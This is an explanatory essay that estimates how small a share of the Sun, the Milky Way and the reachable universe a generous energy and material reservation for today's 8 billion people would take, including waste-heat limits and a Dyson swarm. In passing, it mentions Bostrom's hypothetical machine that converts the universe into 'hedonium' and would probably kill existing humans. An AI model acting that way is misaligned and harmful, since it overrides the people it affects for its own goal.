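# How much of the reachable universe a flourishing life for every living person would cost

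## The question, the units and the size of the reachable universe

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is limited because the expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. Common estimates of its size are around 10^20 stars. Philosophers and physicists use the term in work on the long-term future, where they estimate how much a spacefaring civilization could achieve and debate what it ought to do with these resources.

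A recurring claim in that literature is that a minute fraction of the endowment would give each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today a splendid life. If that is right, people who disagree about everything else, such as whether distant galaxies should hold digital minds or stay empty, could still agree to guarantee this, because each would give up almost nothing.

A reservation is a quantity of resources that a civilization keeps for existing humans, whatever it does with the rest. Existing humans are the roughly 8 billion people alive today, excluding their descendants and any copies of them. The resource share of a reservation is the reservation divided by a stated total. Most of the difficulty is in the total, which may be the Sun's output, the matter in the Solar System or the whole cosmic endowment.

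### A guarantee that rival views could accept

The reasoning behind the claim starts from the fact that some goals saturate, meaning that they need no more resources after a certain point. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers such goals in a world where machines far more capable than people have multiplied economic output many times over. Its example is a yearly income of $40,000 for everybody. In 2017 this would have cost between two and four times the world's annual output, depending on how one counts output. After six doublings of the world economy, it would cost 5% of annual output.

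It hardly matters whether a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output or nothing, because 0.1% would achieve little. For an extremely rich state, going from 0% to 0.1% could decide whether everyone on Earth lives well, and going from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that a world of plenty should avoid having exactly zero generosity. They call having at least a little "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity.

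They offer several reasons for wanting it. Many people have modest interests that go unmet today only because resources are scarce, and those people would prefer such a future. Someone unsure which moral view is correct can honor a moral claim that takes few resources to satisfy, in case it is valid. Anyone who feels some duty to be generous, or merely not to be a jerk, also has a reason. The proposal is attractive as common ground because it doesn't require any single ethical theory to be true.

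It depends on the goal having no direct opponents and competing with other goals only by using up resources. Someone who objected to human beings living on would have no reason to agree, however few resources the goal required. The goal must also require few resources, and whether it does can be calculated.

Whether a low *share* is the right thing to look for is a separate dispute, and an old one for this subject. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a machine that treats pleasure as the only good and so converts the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Existing humans would probably die in the process. He suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and whatever they might become, and observed that the machine would still achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms".

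The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects judging the decision to spare the Milky Way by the fraction of the universe it gives up. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström 2014), he argues that the decision changes nothing outside the Milky Way, so the pleasure in other galaxies has no bearing on whether it is right. Inside the Milky Way, it might mean 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 happier ones. To him, defending that by pointing to the other galaxies looks like defending a murder by pointing to the 7 billion people who survive it. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that anyone who acts on it can claim to place great weight on morality.

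This is a good objection to one use of the claim. If only pleasure counts, losing a tiny share of an enormous total is still an enormous loss. The objection has less force against the use that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn have in mind, which is closer to a bargain. A believer in hedonium who might otherwise get nothing, because people with other ideas also want the galaxies, can willingly accept the loss of one galaxy in billions while still regretting it.

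The exchange also shows why a second kind of share is needed, the value share, which is the part of achievable value that a reservation gives up. For the hedonist in Bostrom's example, twice the matter yields twice the pleasure, so the value share equals the resource share. The two shares can differ on other views of what is valuable.

### Watts, joules and the Sun

A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Joules measure a stock, like the litres of water in a tank, while watts measure a flow, like the litres per second running through a pipe. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Pulling the planet Mercury apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off roughly every 80 minutes.

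Numbers of this size are manageable only as powers of ten. Multiplying two of them means adding the exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. A negative exponent marks a fraction, so 10^-9 is one billionth. A factor of ten is one "order of magnitude", and estimates in this field are often stated with no better precision than that.

Humanity today controls around 12 trillion watts (1.2 × 10^13), according to the philosopher Toby Ord. That is 1,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. The 12 trillion watts are equal to about 0.007% of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, 3 parts in 10^14 of the Sun's whole output, and about 8 parts in 10^35 of the light of 4 × 10^20 suns. Because these shares differ by up to thirty orders of magnitude, a share is meaningful only if the total is stated.

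Time causes a similar problem, because a share of a flow equals the same share of the stock only when the reservation lasts as long as the source does. The Sun should shine much as it does now for about another 5 billion years. Reserving its entire output for a thousand years would take 100% of the flow during that time, but only one part in 5 million of the remaining stock.

Nearly all of the Sun's light now escapes into space. The standard proposal for capturing it is a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how one might build a swarm. They prefer separate collectors to a solid shell because separate collectors bear no great internal forces and so need no exotic materials. The collectors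 would sometimes shade one another and would need to be kept from colliding, but so much light is available that losing some of it hardly matters.

The material for the collectors would come from Mercury. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is far more than a mirror needs. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining, the mined material is made into orbiting collectors, and the collectors beam back energy for more mining. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into throwing material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to process and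 put in place. Because each batch provides energy to mine a larger one, growth is exponential. Dismantling Mercury takes a little over 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

The 31-year figure doesn't have to be right. Because of the feedback in their calculation, somewhat worse assumptions would lengthen the schedule without ruining the project, provided that machines can do all the building unaided. The one-third efficiency matters more, because supplying a promised number of *usable* watts takes about three times as many watts of sunlight. When a reservation and a total are both measured in raw sunlight, this factor cancels out.

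### How far anything can travel

Beyond the Sun, the size of the endowment depends on how many stars a civilization can get to, and here cosmology sets the outer limit. The space between distant galaxies is stretching. In the model that most cosmologists accept, known as ΛCDM, the stretching speeds up, until in the far future the distance between any two remote galaxies doubles every 12 billion years. (Gravity keeps the Milky Way and its near neighbours, the Local Group, from being pulled apart in this way.)

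Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates what this means for travel. He measures in comoving distance, which is distance as it stands today with all later stretching divided out, so that a galaxy stays at the same comoving distance from Earth even while the actual gap grows. A ray of light that leaves Earth now will cover a comoving distance of

∫ c dt / a(t), taken from today to the infinite future,

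where c is the speed of light and a(t), the scale factor, is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. Since a(t) ends up growing exponentially, the integral has a finite value. A rough way to see it: once lengths double every 12 billion years, light covers in each such period only half the comoving distance it covered in the one before, and a series of halves adds up to a finite sum. The sum in this case is 16.5 billion light years.

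Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It is much smaller than the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light years, because much of the light now arriving on Earth set out when the galaxies were closer together. Less than 5% of observable galaxies are within reach of anything launched today, and the sphere loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year.

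A spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction F of light speed gets F times as far as light does. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the matter within its reach is F³ of the maximum. At half the speed of light, it can reach an eighth of that maximum, and at a tenth of the speed of light, a thousandth. Below about 2% of light speed, the amount starts to depend on how galaxies are distributed near us, and below about 0.2%, a civilization may never leave the Milky Way.

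A craft that fires its engine once and then coasts gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, because the expansion of the universe reduces its momentum. To hold a constant average speed, it has to thrust all the way or break the trip into many hops and accelerate again at each stop. Ord estimates that coasting reduces the reachable distance by up to half, though a craft that has lost most of its speed needs little braking at the end.

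Spacecraft travelling at a constant speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. By then, many of today's stars will have burnt out, but small red ones will still be shining and new stars will still be forming.

All of this assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating. Cosmologists describe the behaviour of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, with a number called w. ΛCDM sets w at exactly -1, and measurements put it within about 10% of that. Any value between -1 and -1/3 leaves the picture much the same, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w were below -1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilization would have far less time. If w were above -1/3, light could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord suspects that even then the usable resources would be finite,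 partly because most matter may well have decayed before anyone reached it. Any fixed reservation would then be a smaller share of the total, so this uncertainty does little to weaken the claim.

### From galaxies to stars

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how hard it would be to send a probe to every reachable galaxy, and their galaxy counts are a by-product. In their scheme the launch is the easy part, since a fixed launcher powered by a Dyson swarm can do the pushing. Stopping is harder, because the probe must carry its own brakes. The governing formula is the rocket equation in its relativistic form:

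v/c = tanh( s × ln(m₀/m₁) )

Here v is the speed the probe has to shed, m₀ is its mass at launch, m₁ is the mass that remains after braking, and s measures how well the fuel performs. The value of s is 0.567 for antimatter, 0.0843 for nuclear fusion and 0.0397 for nuclear fission. Because the mass ratio is inside a logarithm, the fuel required rises very steeply once the speed is high relative to the fuel's performance. To stop a 30-gram machine from 80% of light speed, a fusion rocket has to start at 13.6 tonnes. From 99%, a fusion rocket would need to start at more than a billion tonnes, and an antimatter rocket at 3.2 kilograms.

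"Eternity in Six Hours" bases its three probe speeds on how the probes brake: 50% of light speed with fission, 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter. Energy hardly limits the choice of speed. Sending two fusion probes to every galaxy within their range takes 1.37 × 10^30 joules, or about six hours of a Dyson swarm's output. With a payload of 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, it would take 11,400 years of output, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

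To convert distance into a number of galaxies, they multiply the volume that the probes can reach by the density of galaxies in the observable universe, which has about 170 billion "bright" galaxies in 1.3 × 10^31 cubic parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years). Repeating the calculation with these rounded figures gives results about 10% below the printed ones, a difference too small to matter here. Ord uses a newer, higher density and gets 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which he rounds to 20 billion to signal the uncertainty. Combining his total with his rule for slower craft allows us to compare the two sets of estimates at each speed.

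| Speed (share of light speed) | Armstrong and Sandberg: distance, in billions of light years | Armstrong and Sandberg: galaxies | Ord's rule: distance, in billions of light years | Ord's rule: galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.3 | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 16.3 | 19 billion |

At 99% of light speed the two counts differ by a factor of nearly 5, and at 50% by a factor of about 22. Much of the difference arises because Armstrong and Sandberg let their probes coast, so expansion slows them down. Probes that start slower lose more distance, and at half light speed theirs cover almost exactly half of Ord's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg also use slightly older measurements of the expansion, which shortens their distances a little further. The shorter reach accounts for a factor of about 1.8 at 99%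 of light speed and 8.5 at 50%. The remaining factor, about 2.5 at every speed, comes from Armstrong and Sandberg counting bright galaxies, while Ord's density includes many faint ones.

Bostrom's estimate in *Superintelligence*, reprinted in the LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment*, uses speeds of 50% and 99% of the speed of light. He regards the results as close to upper bounds on what our descendants could acquire, since nothing travels faster than light and the universe's expansion is accelerating. In a later paper, Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10^18 to 10^20, citing Armstrong and Sandberg and assuming that no other civilization has reached them first.

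Bostrom then estimates how many lives the stars could support. He assumes that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each life lasting a century. That gives 10^16 lives per planet, or 10^35 lives across 10^20 stars. He thinks this is far too low, because the same material could be used for artificial habitats, or for Dyson swarms that power computers running digital minds. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of the chapter, gives his totals for the computing version as 10^85 operations and 10^58 emulated lives, or about 10^27 operations per life. The two estimates use the same stars but differ by a factor of 10^23 in the number of lives. Lives are therefore a very poor unit for measuring a reservation, and stars and watts are much steadier.

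*Cosmic endowment* (Yudkowsky 2017), an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives another widely circulated figure, 4 × 10^20 reachable stars, without a derivation. Multiplying Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion galaxies by 100 billion stars per galaxy gives about the same number, so the figure presumably applies to probes travelling at 99% of light speed. Bostrom's range is based on the same Armstrong and Sandberg paper but assumes fewer stars per galaxy on average.

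### From stars to energy

The number of galaxies is a poor measure of resources, so Ord's figure of 20 billion doesn't show that his reachable universe is much richer than the others. Galaxies vary enormously in size, and they merge. In its account of the survey behind Ord's galaxy density, Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, says that most galaxies in the first few billion years resembled the small satellites that now surround the Milky Way, and that mergers have since reduced their number. A merger lowers the count without destroying the stars. Ord also notes that if astronomers find many more faint galaxies, the total will rise and the average galaxy will become "less impressive".

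His figures for power show the effect. He puts the Milky Way's light at 4 × 10^37 watts, equal to 100 billion Suns, and that of the whole affectable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts, a billion times as much. Since the affectable universe contains twenty billion galaxies, the average galaxy gives a twentieth of the Milky Way's light. The total equals 10^20 Suns. Yudkowsky's 4 × 10^20 stars would give four times as much light if each were as bright as the Sun, although that star count seems to come from a fifth as many galaxies.

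Some authors skip this correction. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold*, estimates what the Milky Way could support and multiplies by the number of galaxies, as though each were a Milky Way. He warns that the method is only a broad illustration of scale, which is enough for his purpose of showing that the future could be vast. But it is too rough for computing shares. Twenty billion full-sized Milky Ways would give 8 × 10^47 watts, twenty times Ord's figure for the same region, so the share taken by any reservation would look twenty times smaller than it is.

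Stars are not standard units either. Newberry estimates that the Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars. Given Ord's figure for the galaxy's light, the average star would be between a quarter as bright as the Sun and equally bright. For the whole affectable universe, Ord gives a range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars, and most of them are small and dim. When the reservation is in watts, light is a better measure than the number of stars.

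Starlight is also only part of the available energy. Less than 0.1% of a star's mass ever leaves it as light. Matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7% of its mass, so a civilization that could use this process would get far more energy from the same stars. Ord puts the entire energy content of the affectable universe, mass included, at around 10^70 joules. About 69% of that is dark energy, which nobody knows how to tap, and some 98% of the matter is either dark matter or gas so thin that collecting it may never be worthwhile. The amount a civilization could use is therefore very uncertain, but most of the uncertainty is about how far it exceeds starlight. Starlight is a cautious total for a reservation stated in watts, because better engineering would only lower the share reserved.

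### Which errors matter

Estimates for fast probes run from about 10^20 Suns' worth of light to about 2 × 10^21 if one counts every galaxy as a Milky Way. Slow probes lower the bottom of the range to 10^18 stars. How much this uncertainty matters depends largely on what one is dividing.

If existing humans kept the whole Sun, their share would be 2.5 × 10^-21 out of 4 × 10^20 stars, or 10^-18 out of 10^18 stars. The second share is four hundred times the first, but it is hard to imagine anyone granting the first and refusing the second. An error of similar size also matters little for Bostrom's Milky Way preserve. His text leaves "a hundred billion galaxies" for the hedonist, which fits the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe much better than the number any probe could reach. Measured by Ord's starlight, the preserve is one part in a billion, which is still a very small share,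 though a hundred times larger than the passage implies.

If each person is to have a galaxy, 8 billion people would take 40% of the 20 billion within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.13 billion would be enough for only about half of those people, and with probes at half light speed there is one galaxy for every 69 people. An error of a factor of five, which was harmless in the previous case, determines whether everyone could have a galaxy. If people instead reserve a fraction of the total, such as 1%, an error in the total changes only how much that fraction contains.

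For most purposes a round figure is enough, as long as every calculation uses the same one. If 4 × 10^20 stars each have the Sun's output, the total is 1.5 × 10^47 watts. That is about four times Ord's total, so it makes any reservation look like a share about four times smaller, and this difference should be re-examined where a case is close. The smallest total worth listing is the sunlight that strikes the Earth, which Newberry puts at 170,000 trillion watts.

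| Total | Ord's figure (watts) | Working figure (watts) | Working figure in Suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight striking the Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1 / 2.2 billion |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^37 | about 100 billion |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 1.5 × 10^47 | 4 × 10^20 |

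## A million watts for every person

The least power it makes sense to reserve for each person is what keeps their body alive. An adult eats roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day and gives off nearly all of that energy as heat, at a rate of about 100 watts, of which the brain accounts for 20. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that 8 billion people run on 800 billion watts. That is about 5 parts in a million of the sunlight falling on Earth.

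Nobody could live on 100 watts alone. That covers the energy a body uses from food, but not the energy needed to grow the food, and even the best crops store only a few percent of the light that falls on them. Housing, hot water and hospitals also take energy.

### What a decent life takes

Researchers who study energy and poverty measure energy use in gigajoules per person per year. A gigajoule is a billion joules, and one gigajoule per year is about 32 watts. They also distinguish final energy, which reaches the user as fuel or electricity, from primary energy, which is higher because it includes what power stations and refineries lose on the way.

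*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates the minimum energy a person needs from a list of basic material needs that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published in 2018. For each item, it multiplies the amount a person needs by the energy it takes to make and run it. For example, 4 kilograms of new clothes a year, at 100 million joules per kilogram, take 400 million joules, or 13 watts averaged over the year. Another method is to compare countries and see how much energy the healthy, well-schooled ones use, but the result then includes all the waste in those societies.

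The rest of the inventory is modest. Four people share a home with 15 square metres of floor space each. Everyone gets 50 litres of clean water a day, a phone from the age of ten and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Each household has a laptop, a cooker and a fridge-freezer. The inventory also includes schools and hospitals. If the whole world used the most efficient technology available, providing all this would take 15.3 gigajoules of final energy per person per year, or 485 watts. Food and travel each make up about a fifth of that total. National figures range from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules, mostly because some countries are colder or more thinly settled.

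That figure assumes a world that has replaced all its housing. The total rose to 24 gigajoules when Millward-Hopkins and his co-authors allowed people somewhat more space, meat and flying, to 26 when they assumed less advanced technology, and to 40, or about 1,300 watts, when they made both changes. They also warn that bottom-up estimates tend to be low, because it is easier to forget an item than to count it twice.

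Newer estimates are similar. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, use an updated minimum of 22 gigajoules per person per year, or 700 watts, based on current technology. Vélez (2025), in *Providing decent living standards for all is possible*, reports that earlier estimates ranged from 9 to 36 gigajoules. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* and found that transport is the least settled item.

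The choice of list probably matters more than any of these refinements. McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, note that Rao and Min's standard stops at nine years of schooling and leaves out furniture, police, courts, care for the elderly and meals out. They compare it with a fuller standard, based on what groups of British residents regarded as the least anyone should have to live on, plus government services and university education. Providing the fuller standard in the United Kingdom would take about 2.4 times as much spending as Rao and Min's.

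The world as a whole already uses enough energy for the basic list. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag put average final consumption at 55 gigajoules per person a year (1,740 watts), two and a half times their minimum of 22, although half of all countries fall short of what they need. Inequality within countries is part of the problem. Lifting the poorest tenth of each population to the minimum without changing how countries distribute their energy would require average use of 43 gigajoules. A reservation that gives every person an equal portion avoids the need for this extra energy.

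At the upper end, the same source puts the United States at over 200 gigajoules of final energy per person a year, or more than 6,300 watts. *Universal Energy Abundance* (Shastry and Elkind, 2026) counts primary energy, and its highest country is Qatar at 737.6 gigajoules, or 23,400 watts. National averages hide how much the very rich use, but a rough estimate from private flying shows what it might be. A large private jet that burns 1,700 litres of fuel an hour uses about 63 gigajoules an hour. An owner who flew 500 hours a year would average about a million watts on flying alone, before counting any houses or yachts.

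| Level of consumption | Watts per person | Watts for 8 billion people | Relative to the sunlight striking Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body alone | 100 | 8 × 10^11 | 0.0005% |
| Decent living, best technology | 485 | 3.9 × 10^12 | 0.002% |
| Decent living, current technology | 700 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 0.003% |
| World average today (primary energy) | 2,270 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 0.01% |
| United States today (final energy) | 6,300 | 5 × 10^13 | 0.03% |
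| Qatar today (primary energy) | 23,400 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 0.1% |
| A million watts each | 1,000,000 | 8 × 10^15 | 4.7% |

### Shulman's estimate and what it would buy

The million-watt figure comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on the economics of advanced AI. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he imagines an economy in which machines do all the work and keep building more machines until some natural resource runs out. He says that harvesting 5% or 10% of the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere could give each person a million watts. He is rounding down, since 5% would give each person 1.25 million.

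He gets from watts to welfare by way of the brain, which proves that 20 watts can support skilled thought. If computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts would run AI equal to 50,000 human brains. Alternatively, it would run 10,000 robots that each draw as much power as a human body. Many American professionals earn over $100 an hour, and a machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so Shulman values one brain's worth of AI at close to a million dollars a year. For 50,000 of them he gets more than $50 billion per person. (Without the rounding it is $44 billion.)

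This sum is based on the price of skilled work today, when it is scarce. Nobody could sell their 50,000 minds for that much once everybody had 50,000. Shulman expects an hour of a lawyer's or doctor's time to become at least tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. It's more useful to think about what the minds would do. A child could have a superb tutor and a sick person could have a medical team, both available at any hour. Shulman expects people to spend much of their new wealth on things they already buy more of as they get richer, such as housing and medicine.

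The estimate depends on the hardware. If computers needed a hundred times as much power as a brain for the same work, each person would have 500 assistants instead of 50,000, which is still more than almost anyone has today. A harder problem is that if the assistants had interests that mattered morally, they might have their own claims on the energy that runs them. Eight billion people with 50,000 assistants each would have 4 × 10^14 minds working for them.

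The reservation takes 2 × 10^-11 of the Sun's output, so the Sun emits a year's supply for everyone in less than a thousandth of a second. The reservation takes 5 × 10^-32 of the output of 4 × 10^20 stars, or 2 × 10^-31 using Ord's lower total for the reachable universe.

At the one-third efficiency of Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm, all these shares triple. This hardly matters in space, but it matters on Earth because the reservation then needs 14% of the planet's sunlight, much of which never reaches dry land. According to *A Tera-Scale Planet*, the land surface receives 26,800 trillion watts. Panels that turn a third of the light into electricity would need 24,000 trillion, or about 90% of it, which would leave almost nothing for farms, forests or gardens. Even at 50% efficiency, panels would have to cover most of the land or move out to sea, perhaps on the floating platforms Shulman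 mentions.

### The weight of possessions

A decent standard of living requires buildings, roads, pipes and machines as well as energy. In *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world's stock of these things weighed 710 billion tonnes in 2015, excluding the gravel and sand under roads and foundations. The average in the rich countries of the global north was 181 tonnes per person. A decent life takes about 38 tonnes, most of it in housing. Bringing everyone up to that level would add only 12% to the world's stock if new construction served only that purpose.

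There would also be enough energy for this construction. *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* estimates that it would take about 290 × 10^18 joules, which a supply of a million watts per person would provide in ten hours.

Giving all 8 billion people the global north's 181 tonnes of material stock per person would take 1.4 trillion tonnes, about twice the 2015 total. The world's stock grows by more than that in the standard economic scenarios described in REMASS's *Global material use and environmental impact under future economic scenarios* (2026), increasing between fivefold and almost ninefold from 2020 to 2100.

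A person with a million watts would presumably own more than a present-day European. A million watts is about 160 times what an American uses, so a deliberately high guess is 160 times the 181 tonnes, or 29,000 tonnes per person. The Earth's crust has a mass of about 2.8 × 10^22 kilograms, and the main asteroid belt about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms.

| Stock per person | Total for 8 billion people | Share of Earth's crust | Share of the asteroid belt | As a layer of rock over all dry land |
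|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 tonnes (decent living) | 3 × 10^14 kg | 1 × 10^-8 | 1 × 10^-7 | under 1 mm |
| 181 tonnes (global north) | 1.4 × 10^15 kg | 5 × 10^-8 | 6 × 10^-7 | 4 mm |
| 29,000 tonnes (160 times as much) | 2.3 × 10^17 kg | 8 × 10^-6 | 1 × 10^-4 | 60 cm |

Even the extravagant version would take only one part in ten thousand of the asteroid belt's mass. Adding up tonnes assumes that one material can stand in for another, as Streeck and colleagues acknowledge about their own totals, and a shortage of a particular metal could cause difficulties. But minerals such as those in concrete and brick make up most of the weight, and with abundant energy, miners could work ores that are too poor to be worth mining today.

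The last column of the table gives a different impression from the two before it. Taking eight millionths of the crust from the surface would mean stripping more than half a metre of rock from every continent, plus whatever the miners discarded. Reserving a negligible share of the planet's matter can still wreck the part people live on.

### Waste heat

The energy supply runs into the same difficulty sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether in a kettle, a train or a computer. If nuclear reactors supplied a million watts to each of 8 billion people, they would add 8 × 10^15 watts to the heat the Earth already absorbs from the Sun. That is 16 watts for each of the 5.1 × 10^14 square metres of the planet's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, so the reactors would have about four times that effect.

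The Earth can shed extra heat only by radiating more of it into space, and to do that it has to get warmer. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so for small changes

ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight).

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates like a body at 255 degrees above absolute zero. Using these values gives a warming of 255/4 × 16/240, or a little over 4 °C. That leaves out the further warming caused by effects such as the loss of bright ice and the extra water vapour in the air. With these effects included, climate scientists' central estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is around 3 °C. Four times that is 12 °C. Applying a proportional rule this far is crude, but the plan would still be unworkable if the estimate were several degrees too high.

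Shulman treats heat as a hard limit on an industrial Earth. He remarks that with enough nuclear plants, the oceans would eventually boil. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide lingers for centuries. But this advantage doesn't help if people have been promised the power indefinitely.

How much heat our energy use adds to the Earth depends greatly on the source. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter. Power beamed down from collectors in orbit also adds heat, because it brings in sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Wind and water power add no extra heat because they draw on sunlight the planet has already absorbed. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid adding heat too. A panel turns some of the light into electricity, which becomes heat where it is used instead of at the panel, so the planet's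 total stays the same.

Solar panels leave the amount of heat Earth absorbs unchanged only if they are no darker than what they cover. According to *A Tera-Scale Planet*, land reflects about 6,200 of the 26,800 trillion watts it receives, or 23%. If panels collecting 24,000 trillion watts reflected ten percentage points less than the ground beneath them, they would add 2,400 trillion watts of heat. That is almost 5 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, more than the heating from doubling carbon dioxide. Panels on bright desert or snow would add the most heat, while those at sea would add very little because open water already absorbs more than nine-tenths of the light. People could also compensate by making other surfaces more reflective.

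The alternative is to use most of the energy away from Earth. Suppose people agreed to add no more than 1 watt of heat per square metre, a quarter of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. That would allow each person 64,000 watts on Earth from any source, ten times what an American uses now. If everybody lived at the American level, they would add only a tenth of a watt per square metre. The heat limit therefore wouldn't prevent everyone from living comfortably on Earth, but the other 936,000 watts per person would have to be used elsewhere.

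Most of the million watts could be used off Earth with little loss to anyone. Shulman suggests moving computing and energy-hungry industries that produce information, since they need not be near their customers. A drug design, for example, can be sent down from orbit by radio. Of the 50,000 artificial minds per person, about 47,000 would have to work off the planet, and their owner would notice at most a slight delay in their replies. Homes, transport, food and the robots that do housework would stay on Earth, within the 64,000 watts.

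Collectors in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun, at one-third efficiency, would need to cover about 18 million square kilometres, roughly the area of South America, to supply the full million watts per person. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for collectors built from half of Mercury, they would weigh about 70 billion tonnes, a tenth of everything people had built by 2015. Putting the collectors in space doesn't change the share of the Sun's output reserved for people, but it leaves the Earth its own sunlight, which is reserved separately.

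### What watts do not buy

There is some evidence that extra energy stops helping long before a million watts per person. Shastry and Elkind report that above about 120 gigajoules per person a year (3,800 watts), countries that use more energy don't score much better on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. In Stanford University research on about 140 countries, described in Bloomberg's *World Doesn’t Need More Energy to End Poverty, Study Says*, gains in health and well-being levelled off below 79 gigajoules per person a year (2,500 watts).

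Both findings support the view that a few thousand watts are enough for a healthy life. They are weaker evidence that more power would not be worth having, because measures such as access to sanitation cannot rise past 100%, and no country has tried giving each citizen the labour of thousands of skilled minds, some of which might cure the diseases that now limit life expectancy. Whether human wants have a limit is a separate question.

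What a person wants from other people is harder to supply. Rao and Min's inventory lists things that help people to live well but, as Millward-Hopkins and his 2020 co-authors stress, are not sufficient for it. Machines may make good tutors and nurses, and Shulman argues that most parents would come to prefer a robot nanny because it could be much more patient and attentive. But someone who wants the company of an old friend wants that particular friend, who may be busy. Each person has only 24 hours in a day, so the number of people fixes the supply of human attention.

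Status is scarce because it depends on rank. A large house impresses the neighbours only if theirs are smaller, and giving everybody a million watts would not change anyone's rank. Somebody who wants to be the richest person in town would gain nothing from the reservation and might even lose by it.

Freedom, by contrast, takes almost no energy or materials. Streeck and colleagues name the freedom to gather and to dissent among the dimensions of a decent life, but their inventory of materials has no entry for it. A person could have a million watts and still be a prisoner. A whole population could have that much power per person but depend on a single authority able to cut it off, which would give people good reason not to voice dissent. A promise of electrical power is worth more if the recipients also control the supply.

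Finally, many people want to live in a particular place, and energy can't make more of it. The Earth has about 1.9 hectares of dry land per person, including ice caps and deserts. With enough power, builders could put up a perfect copy of Venice in the Sahara or in orbit. Some people would be happy with the copy, but a family that has lived in Venice for four centuries probably would not.

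## Leaving Earth its sunlight

Someone who wants to keep living in Venice, or beside a particular forest, needs the living Earth as well as a supply of power. Reserving the planet for them would mean leaving it in its orbit, with its seas, wildlife and sunlight, while a Dyson swarm collected the rest of the Sun's output.

### How much light the Earth gets

The Sun shines equally in every direction. By the time its light has travelled as far as Earth, a distance d of 1.496 × 10^11 metres, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, whose radius R is 6.37 × 10^6 metres, intercepts a disc of that light with area πR². Its share is therefore

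πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = 4.5 × 10^-10,

or one part in 2.2 billion. As a share of the output of 4 × 10^20 stars, it is 1.1 × 10^-30.

### A window in the swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit between the Sun and the Earth, with enough mirrors to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. If the mirrors overlapped very little, almost no direct sunlight would get past them. Because most of the construction comes at the end of the schedule, people on Earth would notice little for more than two decades and then lose their daylight within a few years. Plants and plankton would die, along with nearly everything that eats them.

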